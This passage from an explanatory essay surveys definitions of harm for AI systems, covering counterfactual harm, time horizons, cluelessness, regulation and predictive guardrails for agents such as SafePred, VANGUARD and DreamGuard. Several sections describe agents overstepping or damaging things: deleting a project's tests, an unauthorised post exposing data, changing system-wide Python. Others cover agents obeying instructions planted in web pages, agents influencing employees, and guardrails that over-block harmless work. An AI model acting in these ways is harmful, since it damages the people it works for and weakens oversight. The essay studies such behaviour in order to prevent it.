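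The default utility deals with omission. Robin had no reason to expect golf clubs, so he doesn't fall below the default when Batman keeps them. A waiter who receives no tip falls below it in America, but not in a country where nobody expects tips.

Whether an action counts as strict harm can also depend on which alternatives the causal model includes. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car ahead. This injures its driver, Bob, but less severely than the collision would have. They count this as harm but not as *strict harm*, because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob claims that he could have steered clear if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the model includes alerting him as an option, the car strictly harmed him.

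The two definitions can disagree when a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction to the drug. Beckers and colleagues argue that the obvious default action is to prescribe the drug, so the formula of Richens and colleagues gives zero harm even though the doctor clearly harmed the patient. Their own definition avoids this problem because its default utility doesn't have to match the result of any default action. Richens and colleagues reply that a default action is only a point of comparison and needn't be what a good doctor would do. To find out whether the drug harmed the patient, they say, it should be compared with giving no drug, which makes the harm positive.

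A case from Richens and colleagues is harder to resolve. An officer decides not to swim out to a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter then kills the soldier. If the officer had attempted a rescue, another sharpshooter would have killed the soldier. Under their formula, the officer did no harm, since the soldier would have died either way. Under the rival definition, the officer harmed him, because the rescue succeeds if we hold fixed that the other sharpshooter didn't fire. Lowering the default utility far enough would clear the officer, but it would also clear the sharpshooter who killed the soldier. The step that gives the right answer for Batman gives a doubtful one here, so the definition needs a further rule about which facts to hold fixed.

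The causal definition is also harder to calculate, because it requires searching through alternatives and sets of fixed facts. Beckers and colleagues expect most practical models to be small enough for this search. Richens and colleagues point out that even their simple drug model is too large, because the dose can take any value in a range.

### One moment, an end state or a whole course

Neither definition specifies a period of time. The outcome can be a patient's health at one moment, their condition when treatment ends, or their health over decades. Whoever applies the definition has to choose, and the choice can determine whether the treatment counts as harmful.

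Suppose a patient's welfare would be 5 a year without treatment. With treatment, it would be 8 a year for four years and then 2 a year for six. The table shows the results of applying Richens and colleagues' formula to different choices of outcome.

| Outcome | With treatment | Without treatment | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare in year 4 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Welfare in year 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Total over 4 years | 32 | 20 | 0 |
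| Total over 8 years | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Total over 10 years | 44 | 50 | 6 |
| Each of the 10 years separately | 8 or 2 | 5 | 18 |

The treatment is a net benefit of 12 after four years, makes no difference overall after eight, and is a net harm of 6 after ten. The last two rows cover the same ten years but combine them differently. If wₜ is the patient's welfare in year t with treatment, then

netting: max(0, sum of (5 − wₜ)) = 6

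counting every shortfall: sum of max(0, 5 − wₜ) = 18

Netting lets the four good years make up for part of the six bad ones. Counting every shortfall adds up the bad years and records the good years separately as a benefit of 12. Benefit minus harm is −6 with either method, so the choice of method doesn't affect an agent that only maximises expected utility. It does affect a harm-averse agent. Over eight years, netting gives zero harm, and the harm-averse agent is indifferent between treating and not treating. Counting every shortfall gives a harm of 12, so the agent refuses to treat at any positive λ.

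The case for netting is that people often accept a bad period to get a better one later. Suppose an operation reduces a patient's welfare to 0 for a year and then raises it to 8 for nine years, for a total of 72, compared with 50 without the operation. The only shortfall is 5, in the first year, but an agent that counts this as harm will refuse to operate if the weight on harm, λ, is above 4.4. Richens and colleagues used weights of 10 and 100 in the drug experiment.

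Netting also has a serious drawback, because an agent can use early benefits to offset later harm. This is hard to defend if the patient didn't agree to the exchange, or if earlier good years can't make up for the later harm, such as a disability or death. It is wrong if the losses fall on somebody else. If one person gets the four good years and another the six bad ones, the second person suffers a harm of 18, which the first person's benefit does not reduce. A reasonable compromise would be to net within one person's life when that person has accepted the trade, and to count every shortfall otherwise, but then the system has to know what people have accepted.

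Discounting can reverse the result under netting. If each year counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the ten-year treatment becomes a net benefit of about 1.1, so the netted harm is zero. The discounted shortfalls still add up to about 9.2.

The stretch of time matters for pre-emption too. Suppose a thief takes Robin's golf clubs a week before another thief would have. The first thief did no harm if we consider only whether Robin has clubs at the end of the month. If we consider the whole month, the harm is the loss of a week's use of the clubs, which still seems too little.

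### Definitions that look at two moments or one step

Some recent definitions for AI systems cover only a small part of the possible outcome. Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Owner-Harm*, study agents that damage the organisation that deploys them, for example by leaking its passwords. By their definition, a sequence of actions causes owner-harm if

U(state after the actions) < U(state before the actions)

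and at least one of the actions helped to cause the change. U is the owner's utility.

This definition works well for sudden damage such as a leaked password. But it compares two moments, so later losses count only if U already accounts for them when the agent stops. If U measures how well the owner's software works now, an agent that deletes the tests counts as harmless because the software still works. The definition can also miss harm that happens between the two moments. Zhang and Jiang mention a Meta agent whose unauthorised post exposed operational data for two hours in March 2026. If the sequence of actions includes taking the post down, the exposure counts only to the extent that it leaves the owner worse off afterwards.

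Comparing before with after also differs from the comparative account. Suppose an outage is about to cost the owner $100,000 and an agent limits the loss to $30,000. The owner ends up worse off than before, and the agent's actions helped bring about that state, so the definition can count a successful rescue as harm. It can also miss harm. If the owner would have earned $50,000 but the agent's mistake reduces this to $10,000, the owner is still better off than before, so the mistake doesn't count as harm under the definition.

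Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do compare with an alternative action, but only one step at a time. Their *harm rate* is the probability that the chosen action a gives a person a worse outcome at step t than a reference action a′ would have:

harm rate = P(Yₜ(a) < Yₜ(a′))

At each step, the agent's reward is the outcome minus β times the harm rate, where β is the weight of the penalty. The agent maximises the discounted sum of these rewards.

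Li and colleagues tested the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, each covering 60 months. A policy trained without the penalty had an average outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 26.8%. With β = 5, the outcome fell to 5.11 and the harm rate to 8.1%. These figures assume that a patient's outcomes under two different treatments are uncorrelated given their condition. The data can't show whether that is true, so the researchers repeated the calculation with other correlations, and the harm rate rose to as much as 11.3%. They evaluated the policies with the same kind of harm estimate they used in training, so the results don't independently confirm that fewer patients would suffer harm.

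The method includes later steps, but it does not attribute harm in those steps to earlier actions. Suppose the ten-year treatment is a single injection at the start, and a doctor makes a new decision each year. In the first year the patient's welfare is 8 instead of 5, so the method finds no harm. By year 5 the damage has appeared, and welfare will be 2 whatever the doctor does. The method compares that year's action with the reference action in a patient who has already had the injection, so it again finds no harm. The total harm it finds is zero, although the patient lost 18 units of welfare.

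The poor years lower the return, but only by their ordinary discounted weight, because the extra penalty meant to make the agent harm-averse never applies to them. An impact measure that looks only at the last step has the same gap, which lets an agent drop a vase without penalty. The extension that Richens and colleagues suggest for reinforcement learning has it too, because it compares only the immediate rewards of the chosen and default actions. In both cases, the designer could close the gap by comparing what follows over a longer period.

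### Three treatments that go in a circle

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, object that counterfactual harm can give inconsistent rankings when there are more than two options. In their invented example, patients have latent tuberculosis, an infection that isn't yet causing active disease. There are six possible outcomes, ranked from worst to best:

1. death within a year
2. tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics
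3. tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics
4. latent tuberculosis
5. a cure with side effects
6. a cure without side effects

The treatments lead to these outcomes:

| Treatment | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | Death: 1/6 | Latent: 5/6 |
| Strong antibiotics | Resists strong antibiotics: 1/2 | Cure with side effects: 1/2 |
| Weak antibiotics | Resists weak antibiotics: 5/6 | Cure without side effects: 1/6 |

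Suppose doctors switch to a new treatment whenever it helps at least as many patients as it harms. Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics give between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients a better outcome. The exact share depends on which patients do well under each option, which doctors can't learn from trials. Weak antibiotics also improve on strong ones for between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients. The doctors therefore switch twice and end up with weak antibiotics, which leave between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients worse off than no treatment would have.

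Sawant and Stensrud trace the problem to counting how many patients gain or lose without considering how much, so that avoiding death counts the same as avoiding nausea. They recommend comparing expected utilities instead, which always gives a consistent order once someone has assigned a utility to each outcome. However, treatments 1 and 2 in the earlier example have the same expected utility, although one of them kills patients who would have lived.

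The harm-averse objective of Richens and colleagues avoids the circle and keeps that distinction. It accounts for the size of each harm and compares every option with one default, so each treatment gets a single score. Suppose the utilities are the numbers 1 to 6, the default is no treatment, and a patient's outcomes under different treatments are independent. All three options then have an expected utility of 3.5. Expected harm is 0 for no treatment, about 0.69 for weak antibiotics and about 0.83 for strong ones, so any positive λ ranks them in that order, from best to worst.

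The objective favours switching treatments only if expected utility rises by more than λ times the expected harm. Each switch therefore raises expected utility, so the doctors can never return to an earlier treatment through such switches, even if each new treatment becomes the default for the next comparison.

The drawback is a bias towards the default. In this example, all three treatments have the same expected utility, so the doctors would stay with whichever was the default. The result also depends heavily on the utilities. Sawant and Stensrud show that utilities that preserve the same ranking of outcomes can produce any ordering of the treatments. One set puts strong antibiotics first and no treatment last, and another reverses that order.

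Those numbers also have to cover everything that happens after the first year. Drug-resistant tuberculosis can kill a patient later, but in this example such a death counts only through the utility assigned to being infected at the end of the year.

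## Can a definition of harm count every later consequence?

One way to avoid choosing a period is to include all of it. If wᵢₜ is the welfare of person i in year t, the harm done by an action a is

H(a) = sum over every person i and every later year t of max(0, wᵢₜ(default) − wᵢₜ(a))

One definition that counts every later consequence applies Richens and colleagues' formula to each year separately and extends it to everyone the action affects. It has no cut-off, so an agent can't improve its score by postponing a loss past one, and the designer doesn't have to guess how long the agent could delay a loss. Harm to bystanders counts as much as harm to users.

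There is also a moral case for counting every later consequence. A child who drinks from a poisoned well in 30 years will be just as ill as one who drinks from it today. If the later illness is less certain, that is a reason to weight the harm by its probability, not to ignore all harm after some date.

### Small acts and who is born

Nobody could calculate the total harm from every later consequence of an act. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman argued that we can foresee only a tiny part of the consequences of our acts. He was arguing against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences.

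In *Cluelessness*, Greaves gives the example of stopping to help an old lady across the road. This slightly delays both people, who then slightly delay others. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a difference of seconds changes which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born, and everything that child does is a consequence of stopping to help.

Some philosophers have hoped that an act's later effects fade. Greaves replies that the number of people whose existence depends on the act grows with each generation. We also can't expect the good and bad effects to cancel out. If 10,000 effects are each equally likely to add or subtract one unit, the total is about 80 units from zero on average, and with a million effects it is about 800. Once all effects are counted, an act that looks better has only about a 50% chance of having better consequences.

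Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, doubts that comparing the consequences of two acts until the end of history is meaningful without a startling assumption about what would have happened. Slater points out that the problem doesn't arise in "closed scenarios", which are described so that effects can't spread indefinitely. The gridworlds used to test impact penalties are closed in this sense, so success in them doesn't show that anyone could calculate H in the real world.

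### Why expected harm doesn't cancel

Greaves thinks the old lady's case poses no problem for practical decisions, because those decisions depend on expected consequences. For every story in which helping her leads to an extra dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally probable one in which not helping her does, so the two cancel out.

Lenman rejects this reasoning because it relies on the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when no evidence favours any of them. The principle can contradict itself. For example, we might know only that a book's cover has a single colour. The chance that it is red is then 1/2 if we divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", but 1/n if we divide them into n different colours. Greaves replies that this only shows the principle needs restrictions. Doctors rely on something like it whenever they draw conclusions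 from a medical trial.

Greaves is more worried about *complex cluelessness*, in which there are reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. For example, giving out malaria bednets prevents children's deaths, and this affects the size of the population for decades. There are serious arguments that this effect is good and serious arguments that it is bad, and the two sides aren't symmetric. Greaves suggests representing this uncertainty as a set of probability functions that differ on which act is best. One rule would permit any act unless some alternative is better under every function. A stricter rule would permit an act only if no alternative is better under any function, which can rule out every option. An optimiser that needs a single ranking can't get one from the set alone.

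Even in the simple case, unforeseeable effects cancel out in total value but not in total harm. Suppose that, compared with staying at home, a trip to the shops will cause 1,000 deaths and prevent 1,000 others in ways nobody can foresee. The expected number of deaths doesn't change, but H doesn't include the lives saved, so the trip's harm is 1,000 deaths. If staying at home is the default, its harm is zero by definition, so an agent that maximises U − λH with λ = 1 would stay at home unless the trip's other benefits were worth 1,000 lives.

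### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, reach the same result from principles that many people hold. Their target is non-consequentialist morality, which gives special weight to not doing harm. They assume that:

1. Almost every act has large unforeseeable effects, which include harms and benefits.
2. Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing it.
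3. Reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons for giving them equal benefits.
4. Reasons for benefiting people are no stronger than reasons for allowing them to benefit.
5. When outcomes are uncertain, an agent should weight its reasons by the probabilities.
6. The unforeseeable effects matter more than the foreseeable ones.

It follows that people should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen consider this absurd and take it as evidence against combining the second and third assumptions.

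The first assumption depends on effects like those of helping the old lady. The average American driver has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three in every 1,000 accidents are fatal, so roughly one driver in a hundred will be in a fatal accident. An act that changes which drivers exist therefore changes who dies on the roads.

The argument for the third assumption uses a case from the philosopher Philippa Foot. A driver is rushing to save five people from the tide and can arrive in time only by running over someone on the path. Most people think this would be wrong even though it would save more lives. The fourth assumption prevents the benefits of acting from getting the same extra weight as the harms. For example, if you can use a vial of medicine to save one person or let somebody else use it to save five, you should let them use it.

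MacAskill and Mogensen compare everyday life to rolling a pair of magic dice. A low total saves a life, a high total kills someone, and the person rolling gets $1 either way. If the two results are equally likely and a death caused counts twice as much as a life saved, rolling has an expected value of minus half a life, plus a dollar. Driving to the supermarket is a similar gamble with many more lives at stake.

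### Ways out of paralysis

Doing nothing can cause harm rather than merely allow it. Suppose an earthquake throws you on top of someone who will suffocate unless you move. If you stay still, you kill them. An AI system that stops steering a moving car is in a similar position, so a designer can't assume inaction is a harmless default. MacAskill and Mogensen accept that their argument may not require people to sit still, but they expect it to require something almost as unappealing.

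Another reply restricts the constraint to harm that someone intends or uses as a means, since shoppers don't intend distant traffic deaths. *The Paralysis of Deontology? (2021)*, a blog post, credits this suggestion to David O'Brien but notes that most people would also want to forbid running over the person on the path, whose death is only a side effect. The reply is even less useful for AI, because the restriction would miss the side effects that a penalty is supposed to prevent. For example, an agent that deletes a project's tests to tidy up doesn't intend the later fault.

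Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, proposes dropping the extra weight on doing harm when an act doesn't raise anyone's risk of harm, judged in advance. A trip to the shops is as likely to save any particular stranger as to kill them, so it passes. In terms of the harm formula, this roughly means taking the average before discarding the gains:

expected harm: average of max(0, loss)

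harm judged in advance: max(0, average loss)

If an act is equally likely to leave a stranger 10 units worse off or 10 units better off, the first formula gives a harm of 5 and the second gives 0. The second avoids paralysis, but it also excludes harms that Richens and colleagues wanted to count. Their treatment 2 kills patients who are allergic to it, but if nobody knows who is allergic, it lowers every patient's risk of death. Because the second formula judges harm in advance, it gives treatment 2 a harm of zero, the same as treatment 1, which kills nobody.

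MacAskill and Mogensen object to this kind of reply with the example of a town that buys an ambulance controlled by AI. The AI runs over a pedestrian if stopping would cause more deaths among the patients on board. Everyone in town may be safer with the ambulance, but MacAskill and Mogensen think buying it would still be wrong. One possible answer is to check the risk again at each decision. When the ambulance approaches a particular pedestrian, running them over clearly raises that person's risk, so the rule would forbid it, whereas a trip to the shops never involves such a decision.

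MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a different solution, in which people can act if they aim to improve the very long-term future, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction. The expected benefits are then large enough to compete with the unforeseeable harms. But this means that "your every motion must be at the service of posterity". An AI system that followed this solution would have the goal of steering the distant future, which researchers who favour short horizons are trying to avoid.

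### People who wouldn't otherwise exist

H has a time limit of its own. It compares a person's welfare with what it would have been under the default, and this comparison doesn't work for someone who exists only because of the act. MacAskill and Mogensen expect that after hundreds or thousands of years, everyone an act affects will also owe their existence to it. If buried waste leaks after 10,000 years, the people it makes ill may exist only because someone buried it. Under H, none of them would then be worse off, even though the waste made them ill.

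In *A Deontological Approach to Future Consequences*, Gardner argues that there can still be harm-based reasons to protect such people if we distinguish an act's causal consequences from its other consequences. A designer who wants to include these people therefore needs to change the definition of harm as well as remove the cut-off.

### When someone else makes the final choice

Many harmful consequences happen only because someone else makes a choice. MIT's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* point out that we often treat another person's voluntary act as breaking the causal chain. This would exclude most effects of helping an old lady, since they depend on what other people later decide. But the notes add that the reasons for helping people in a famine don't seem to depend on whether a corrupt government or a drought caused it.

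MacAskill and Mogensen describe an arms trader who can sell weapons to a dictator, knowing that the dictator will use them to murder civilians. If the trader refuses, a competitor will make the sale. Most people think the trader should refuse, although the dictator's choice comes between the sale and the deaths. *Deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, a forum post, replies that we might blame the arms trader but not every supplier whose goods made a murder possible. This suggests a narrower idea of causing harm, but someone still has to decide which consequences it covers.

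A reader of *The Paralysis of Deontology?* suggested giving less weight to harm that is caused less directly. The blogger doubted that this would work for MacAskill and Mogensen's *mystery box*. Pressing a button on the box starts a machine with millions of moving parts, and when it finishes, somebody in the front row is dead. Whoever pressed the button clearly killed them, however complicated the machine is. If each causal step reduced the weight of the harm by 1%, a death after 1,000 causal steps would count for almost nothing, just as a death after 1,000 time steps does when γ = 0.99.

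### Counting harm along chosen paths

Richens and colleagues make the choice explicit with *path-specific harm*. The designer draws a causal diagram and selects the paths along which harm should count. The calculation replaces the actual action with the default action along those paths only, and keeps the effects along every other path as they were in reality. It then compares the person's utility in this partly altered world with their actual utility, again counting only losses.

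In the example of the two thieves and Robin's golf clubs, counting harm along all paths misses most of what the first thief did to Robin. If the designer blocks the path from the first theft to the second thief's decision, the second thief stays inactive in the comparison, as in reality. Robin then keeps the clubs, so the whole loss counts as harm by the first thief.

The designer can't tell from the diagram which paths to block. Richens and colleagues compare two cases that have the same diagram. In one, a thief steals $1 from Bob, which prevents a second thief from stealing $2. In the other, Alice can't save Bob from being tortured to death, so she shoots him to spare him the torture. If we score the three possible outcomes in each case as 0, 1 and 2, the harm is 0 when we count all paths and 1 when we block the path through the other person's action. They think 1 is right for the theft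 and 0 is right for the shooting. The designer has to make that moral judgement before using the formula.

In the arms trader example, whether the sale counts as harm depends on which causal paths are included. If all paths are included, the sale does no harm, because the competitor would have supplied the same weapons. Blocking the path through the competitor's decision makes the trader responsible for the deaths. Blocking the path through the dictator's decision removes that responsibility, because the murders then happen whether or not the trader sells. A rule that ignored harm through other people's choices would be especially weak for chatbots, since most of their effects on the world depend on what their users decide. It would ignore the harm done when a user follows a chatbot's bomb recipe or bad medical advice.

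### Foreseeability, probability and reversibility

A definition could instead count only the harm that an agent could foresee. Lenman thinks people should usually ignore consequences that even an ideally conscientious person couldn't foresee. Such a definition excludes most effects of a trip to the shops, but also the damage from a new chemical whose dangers nobody yet understands. If it counts only what the agent actually foresees, the agent can reduce its measured harm by not investigating. A better standard is what a competent investigation would have found, though someone has to decide how much investigation is reasonable.

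A designer might try to be more precise by ignoring any harm with a probability below a threshold, such as one in 1,000. MacAskill and Mogensen object that the same threshold can't be right for one death and for a million. If pressing a button has a one in 1,001 chance of killing a million people, the expected number of deaths is about 999, but the threshold excludes all of them. The threshold also excludes small risks that add up. If an agent takes 10,000 actions and each has a one in 2,000 chance of killing somebody, it will cause five deaths on average, even though no single action reaches the threshold.

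A threshold that falls as the harm gets worse solves the first problem. To solve the second, the designer has to apply the threshold to a whole policy rather than single actions. Both changes bring the rule closer to a calculation of expected harm, which raises the question of how to treat effects that nobody can foresee.

Irreversibility is a useful reason for caution, but a definition of harm should not be limited to irreversible harm. That limit would exclude a long power cut, or a month of severe pain that ends in full recovery. Whether harm is reversible also depends on when somebody discovers it. A chemical leak may be easy to clean up in the first week and impossible after a year. The limit also would not prevent paralysis, because a change in who was born is irreversible and would still count.

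### Limits in law, specifications and safety cases

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to certain harms, including death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The definition has no time limit. It would cover a patient's death that happened because a doctor relied on a system's misreading of a scan, even though the doctor made the final decision. In practice, evidence limits which incidents providers must report. Providers of high-risk systems have to report an incident once they have established a causal link to their system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, which is much harder to do when the harm appears years later.

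Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, Claude should weigh several factors instead of applying one limit. These include how likely and how severe a harm is, whether it is reversible, and whether Claude would contribute to it directly or be a distant cause. Harm that happens through someone else's free choice still counts, but for less. The constitution's absolute prohibitions restrict Claude's own actions and don't require it to stop others from causing the same harms. The constitution avoids making Claude too cautious to act, partly by treating unhelpfulness as undesirable.

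The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models to minimise side effects, especially those that are hard to reverse, and generally to ask for confirmation before actions such as permanently deleting files. These instructions would help with the repository agent, provided it recognises that deleting the tests is hard to reverse. They offer less protection against damage that builds up through many steps that each look easy to undo.

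A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) develops one for an imaginary company, RobotCorp, which wants a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software for robots that work alongside people in places such as car factories. RobotCorp requires a very low risk of physical harm to its own and its customers' employees, and wants losses from code faults caused by the agent to stay below $10 million.

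The team couldn't make a convincing case for the deployment as first proposed. They widened the system under study to include the software development process, how the company learns from problems, and the robots' surroundings, which let them add more controls. They also replaced the decision to deploy the agent with one to invest in further controls and evidence.

Barrett and colleagues list code already in shipped products among the timing challenges. Withdrawing the agent doesn't remove its code from a robot that a factory bought last year. A safety case could therefore count harm for as long as any product containing the code remains in use, rather than for a fixed period. This would still leave out an injury that develops after the robot has been scrapped, unless the case also tracked the people who had worked with it.

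The team also found causal paths that their case had missed. When they compared the case with guidance on the risk from human insiders, they were surprised that it didn't cover the possibility that the agent might influence RobotCorp's employees or help another malicious actor get access to the company's systems.

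## Can delayed harm be foreseen before an agent acts?

All the remedies described so far need a forecast to count later harm before it happens. An inaction rollout predicts what follows if the agent stops, and a terminal value predicts what people will be able to do with the state the agent leaves behind. The formula for counterfactual harm needs two forecasts, one for the agent's action and one for the default. Hindsight ratings also depend on a forecast when the outcomes are simulated.

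Forecasts usually get worse with distance. Suppose a harm lies at the end of a 20-step chain of events, and a model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the probability that it gets the whole chain right is 0.95^20, or about 36%. At 99% accuracy per step, the probability is 82% for 20 steps but only 37% for 100.

This calculation can be too pessimistic, because a forecast of harm doesn't have to get every step right. Anyone who knows that an agent is about to delete the only copy of a project's tests can expect trouble without predicting which programmer will break which function. The calculation can also be too optimistic, because one error can cause others. If a model's forecast relies on a backup that doesn't exist, every later step that depends on that backup will also be wrong.

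### Requests that look harmless

Sometimes a later harm is hard to notice at all. In *Beyond Reactive Safety*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a 100-prompt test of how well language models recognise indirect harm, meaning bad consequences that aren't obvious from the request. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the prompts, which cover areas such as education, work and relationships. A language model then suggested possible long-term consequences of each one. Human annotators checked whether the model's reasoning led to a plausible harm, and labelled each prompt using that reasoning and their own knowledge.

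The researchers also developed a method for simulating how a chatbot's advice might affect society. A language model lists events that the advice could cause, then events that those could cause, and so on. It rates each event's likelihood and severity as low, medium or high, and estimates whether it would happen within days, months or years. The search stops at a set depth or when every new event is unlikely. The model then picks out the most important events, describes how they would affect particular groups, and uses this feedback to revise the advice.

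Sun and colleagues report that the simulation improved results on the 100 prompts by more than 20%, but they don't specify whether they mean percentage points. Other methods, such as having the model reason step by step, performed about as well as one another. The simulation therefore seems to help models notice indirect harm, but annotators based the labels on what they found plausible, without anyone following the advice to see what happened.

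The researchers also tested the method on a case with a known outcome, in which an engineer asks for software that detects emissions tests and temporarily adjusts a car's engine to pass them. The chatbot at first explained how to build it. After the simulation predicted an official investigation and a public outcry, the chatbot advised against the idea. The researchers left out names and dates so that the model couldn't just recall the Volkswagen emissions scandal, but a model trained on news reports could probably still recognise such a famous case.

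Of the mistakes examined in the simulated events, 71.6% were causal inconsistencies. The method also doesn't model how uncertain each chain of events is, and the number of events grows quickly with depth. If every event leads to three others, the fifth level alone contains 243.

A good forecast doesn't guarantee a good answer. In one reported failure case, a user who planned to rob a convenience store asked how long a cousin should wait in the getaway car. The simulation identified groups of people the robbery would harm, and the revised answer urged the user to reconsider, but it then recommended keeping the cousin waiting for as short a time as possible.

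### Guardrails that look ahead

An agent that acts on a computer can do damage before anyone reads its output, so developers often add a *guardrail*, a separate program that checks each action before the agent carries it out. Most guardrails are reactive, meaning they judge an action by what is already visible. A *predictive guardrail* uses a model of the environment to forecast the action's consequences, then warns the agent or blocks the action.

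*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to set up Python for a project. The agent changes the whole computer's Python version, and the project runs. A reactive guardrail would probably allow the change because it fixes the immediate problem. But package managers and important services depend on the old version, and repairing them may require reinstalling the operating system.

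SafePred uses a language model to simulate the agent's environment. The model receives the current screen, the proposed action, the task, the agent's plan, its recent steps and a set of safety rules. It predicts how the screen will change and how the action will affect the rest of the task, including whether it will create irreversible obstacles. It then lists any rules the action would break. If the resulting risk score is too high, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action.

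The long-term forecast is a single description rather than a simulation of every later step. Chen and colleagues chose this design because they consider multi-step simulations unreliable on computers, where the screen can change unexpectedly or an attacker can interfere. A single description avoids errors compounding from step to step, but it can still miss a consequence.

The researchers tested SafePred with an agent based on GPT-4o. On OS-Harm, a benchmark of computer tasks, the share of tasks in which the agent followed the safety rules rose from 87% to 99%, and the share it completed rose from 22% to 35%. On WASP, which tests whether web agents obey malicious instructions planted in web pages, compliance with the safety rules rose from 54.8% to 97.6%. But the WASP results provide no evidence about delayed harm, because the researchers classify all the attacks in WASP as short-term risks.

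Only 44 of the OS-Harm tasks involve what the paper calls long-term risk, such as code with hidden security flaws or changes that make later problems harder to detect. The table converts the paper's percentages for these tasks into task counts.

| Guardrail | Followed the rules | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 10 |
| General safety instructions | 44 | 1 |
| HarmonyGuard, a reactive guardrail | 41 | 3 |
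| SafePred | 44 | 11 |

Chen and colleagues give SafePred's completion rate on these tasks as 35.0%, but no whole number of successes out of 44 gives that figure. It matches the rate for all 100 OS-Harm tasks. The results for the other 56 tasks imply 11 successes on these 44, the number in the table.

With SafePred, the agent avoided violations in three more long-term tasks than it did without a guardrail. General safety instructions matched SafePred's compliance, but the agent completed almost none of its tasks. When the researchers removed the long-term forecast from SafePred, compliance fell to about 93%, the same as without a guardrail. This fits their explanation, although the difference is again only about three tasks. A language model judged compliance, and nobody checked whether the agent's work caused trouble later.

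### Learning what to anticipate

A change can also damage an agent's earlier work. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sets up graphics software to calculate lighting for a game. The software relies on version 580 of the graphics driver. For a later task, the agent plans to install version 590 to train a machine learning model. In this scenario, the new driver removes a component that the lighting software needs, so the update would break the earlier setup. The update would appear routine if a guardrail checked only the second task.

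JANUS is a method for training a guardrail to make such connections. The guardrail first writes a short summary of what the agent will probably do next and what will happen. It then uses the summary and the run so far to label the situation safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe, and blocks the agent only if the label is unsafe. Training rewards each summary according to

(1 − λ) × similarity to what happened next + λ × usefulness for choosing the right label

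GPT-5.5 labelled the 75,180 training examples, which came from simulated runs. With λ = 0.5, the resulting guardrail, VANGUARD, reduced the average rate of successful attacks and other unsafe outcomes on four benchmarks from 39.7% without a guardrail to 7.1%. Six other defences averaged 23.0%. The largest improvement was on LPS-Bench, a test of planning by computer-using agents, where the rate fell from 84.2% to 7.5%.

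A guardrail could get a perfect safety score by blocking everything, so a fair test also measures how much useful work the agent still does. Xiong and colleagues measured this on only one of the four benchmarks, AgentDojo, where the agent completed 68.0% of ordinary tasks with or without VANGUARD. With λ = 0.75, the average rate of unsafe outcomes on three benchmarks fell from 7.2% to 3.4%, but the agent completed only 46.4% of the ordinary AgentDojo tasks. Useful work wasn't measured on LPS-Bench, so the low rate there could be partly due to blocking harmless work.

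The forecasts helped, since the average on those three benchmarks rose to 14.9% when the researchers left forecasting out of the training. When they gave the guardrail an accurate summary of the rest of the run, the average fell only to 5.2%, so most of the remaining failures weren't due to poor forecasts of the agent's next steps.

The researchers also limited how much of each run VANGUARD could see. The table shows the rate of unsafe outcomes.

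| Part of the run visible | AgentDojo | AgentLAB | LPS-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 25% | 14.1% | 20.0% | 49.8% |
| First 50% | 7.2% | 17.3% | 27.9% |
| First 75% | 6.2% | 15.0% | 15.1% |
| All | 5.4% | 8.8% | 7.5% |

On LPS-Bench, nearly half of the runs ended unsafely when VANGUARD saw only the first quarter of each run, compared with 33.2% for one of the other guardrails. Much of VANGUARD's success on this benchmark depends on information that appears later in the run. The summaries used to train it also stop at the end of the simulated run, so they would not include a failure that a driver update caused a month after the agent finished.

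### What prediction costs

Checking every action takes time and computing power. In the OS-Harm tests, SafePred increased the average number of tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes) from about 133,000 to 248,000 per task and roughly tripled the running time.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *DreamGuard* that guardrails based on language models often take several seconds per step, partly because they reread a growing history. Their own guardrail averages 25 milliseconds per check. It uses a small neural network to condense the history into a fixed-size summary, update that summary at each step and predict how the proposed action will change it. From this prediction, the guardrail estimates both the immediate danger and the risk that has built up over several steps. For example, an agent might find an internal file, move it into a workspace folder and later create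 a public link to it. Each step can look routine by itself, but together they expose confidential data.

The guardrail DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of the unsafe runs with long-term risks. In a test with working agents, its safety rate was 72.9% and its task utility was 90.4%. Lin and colleagues describe this as the best balance among the guardrails they tested, but more than a quarter of the cases failed the safety measure.

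The training also gives less weight to warnings further ahead. A step that comes d steps before the hazardous action has a target risk of

exp(−(d − 1)/ρ)

up to a maximum distance of K steps, and zero beyond that. Here ρ controls how quickly the target falls. If ρ were 5 and K were 10, the target would be 1 one step before the hazard, about 0.17 ten steps before and zero eleven steps before. This helps the guardrail avoid raising an alarm over weak early signs, but it also teaches it to treat the earliest steps towards a harm as safe.

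### Do forecasts make agents safer?

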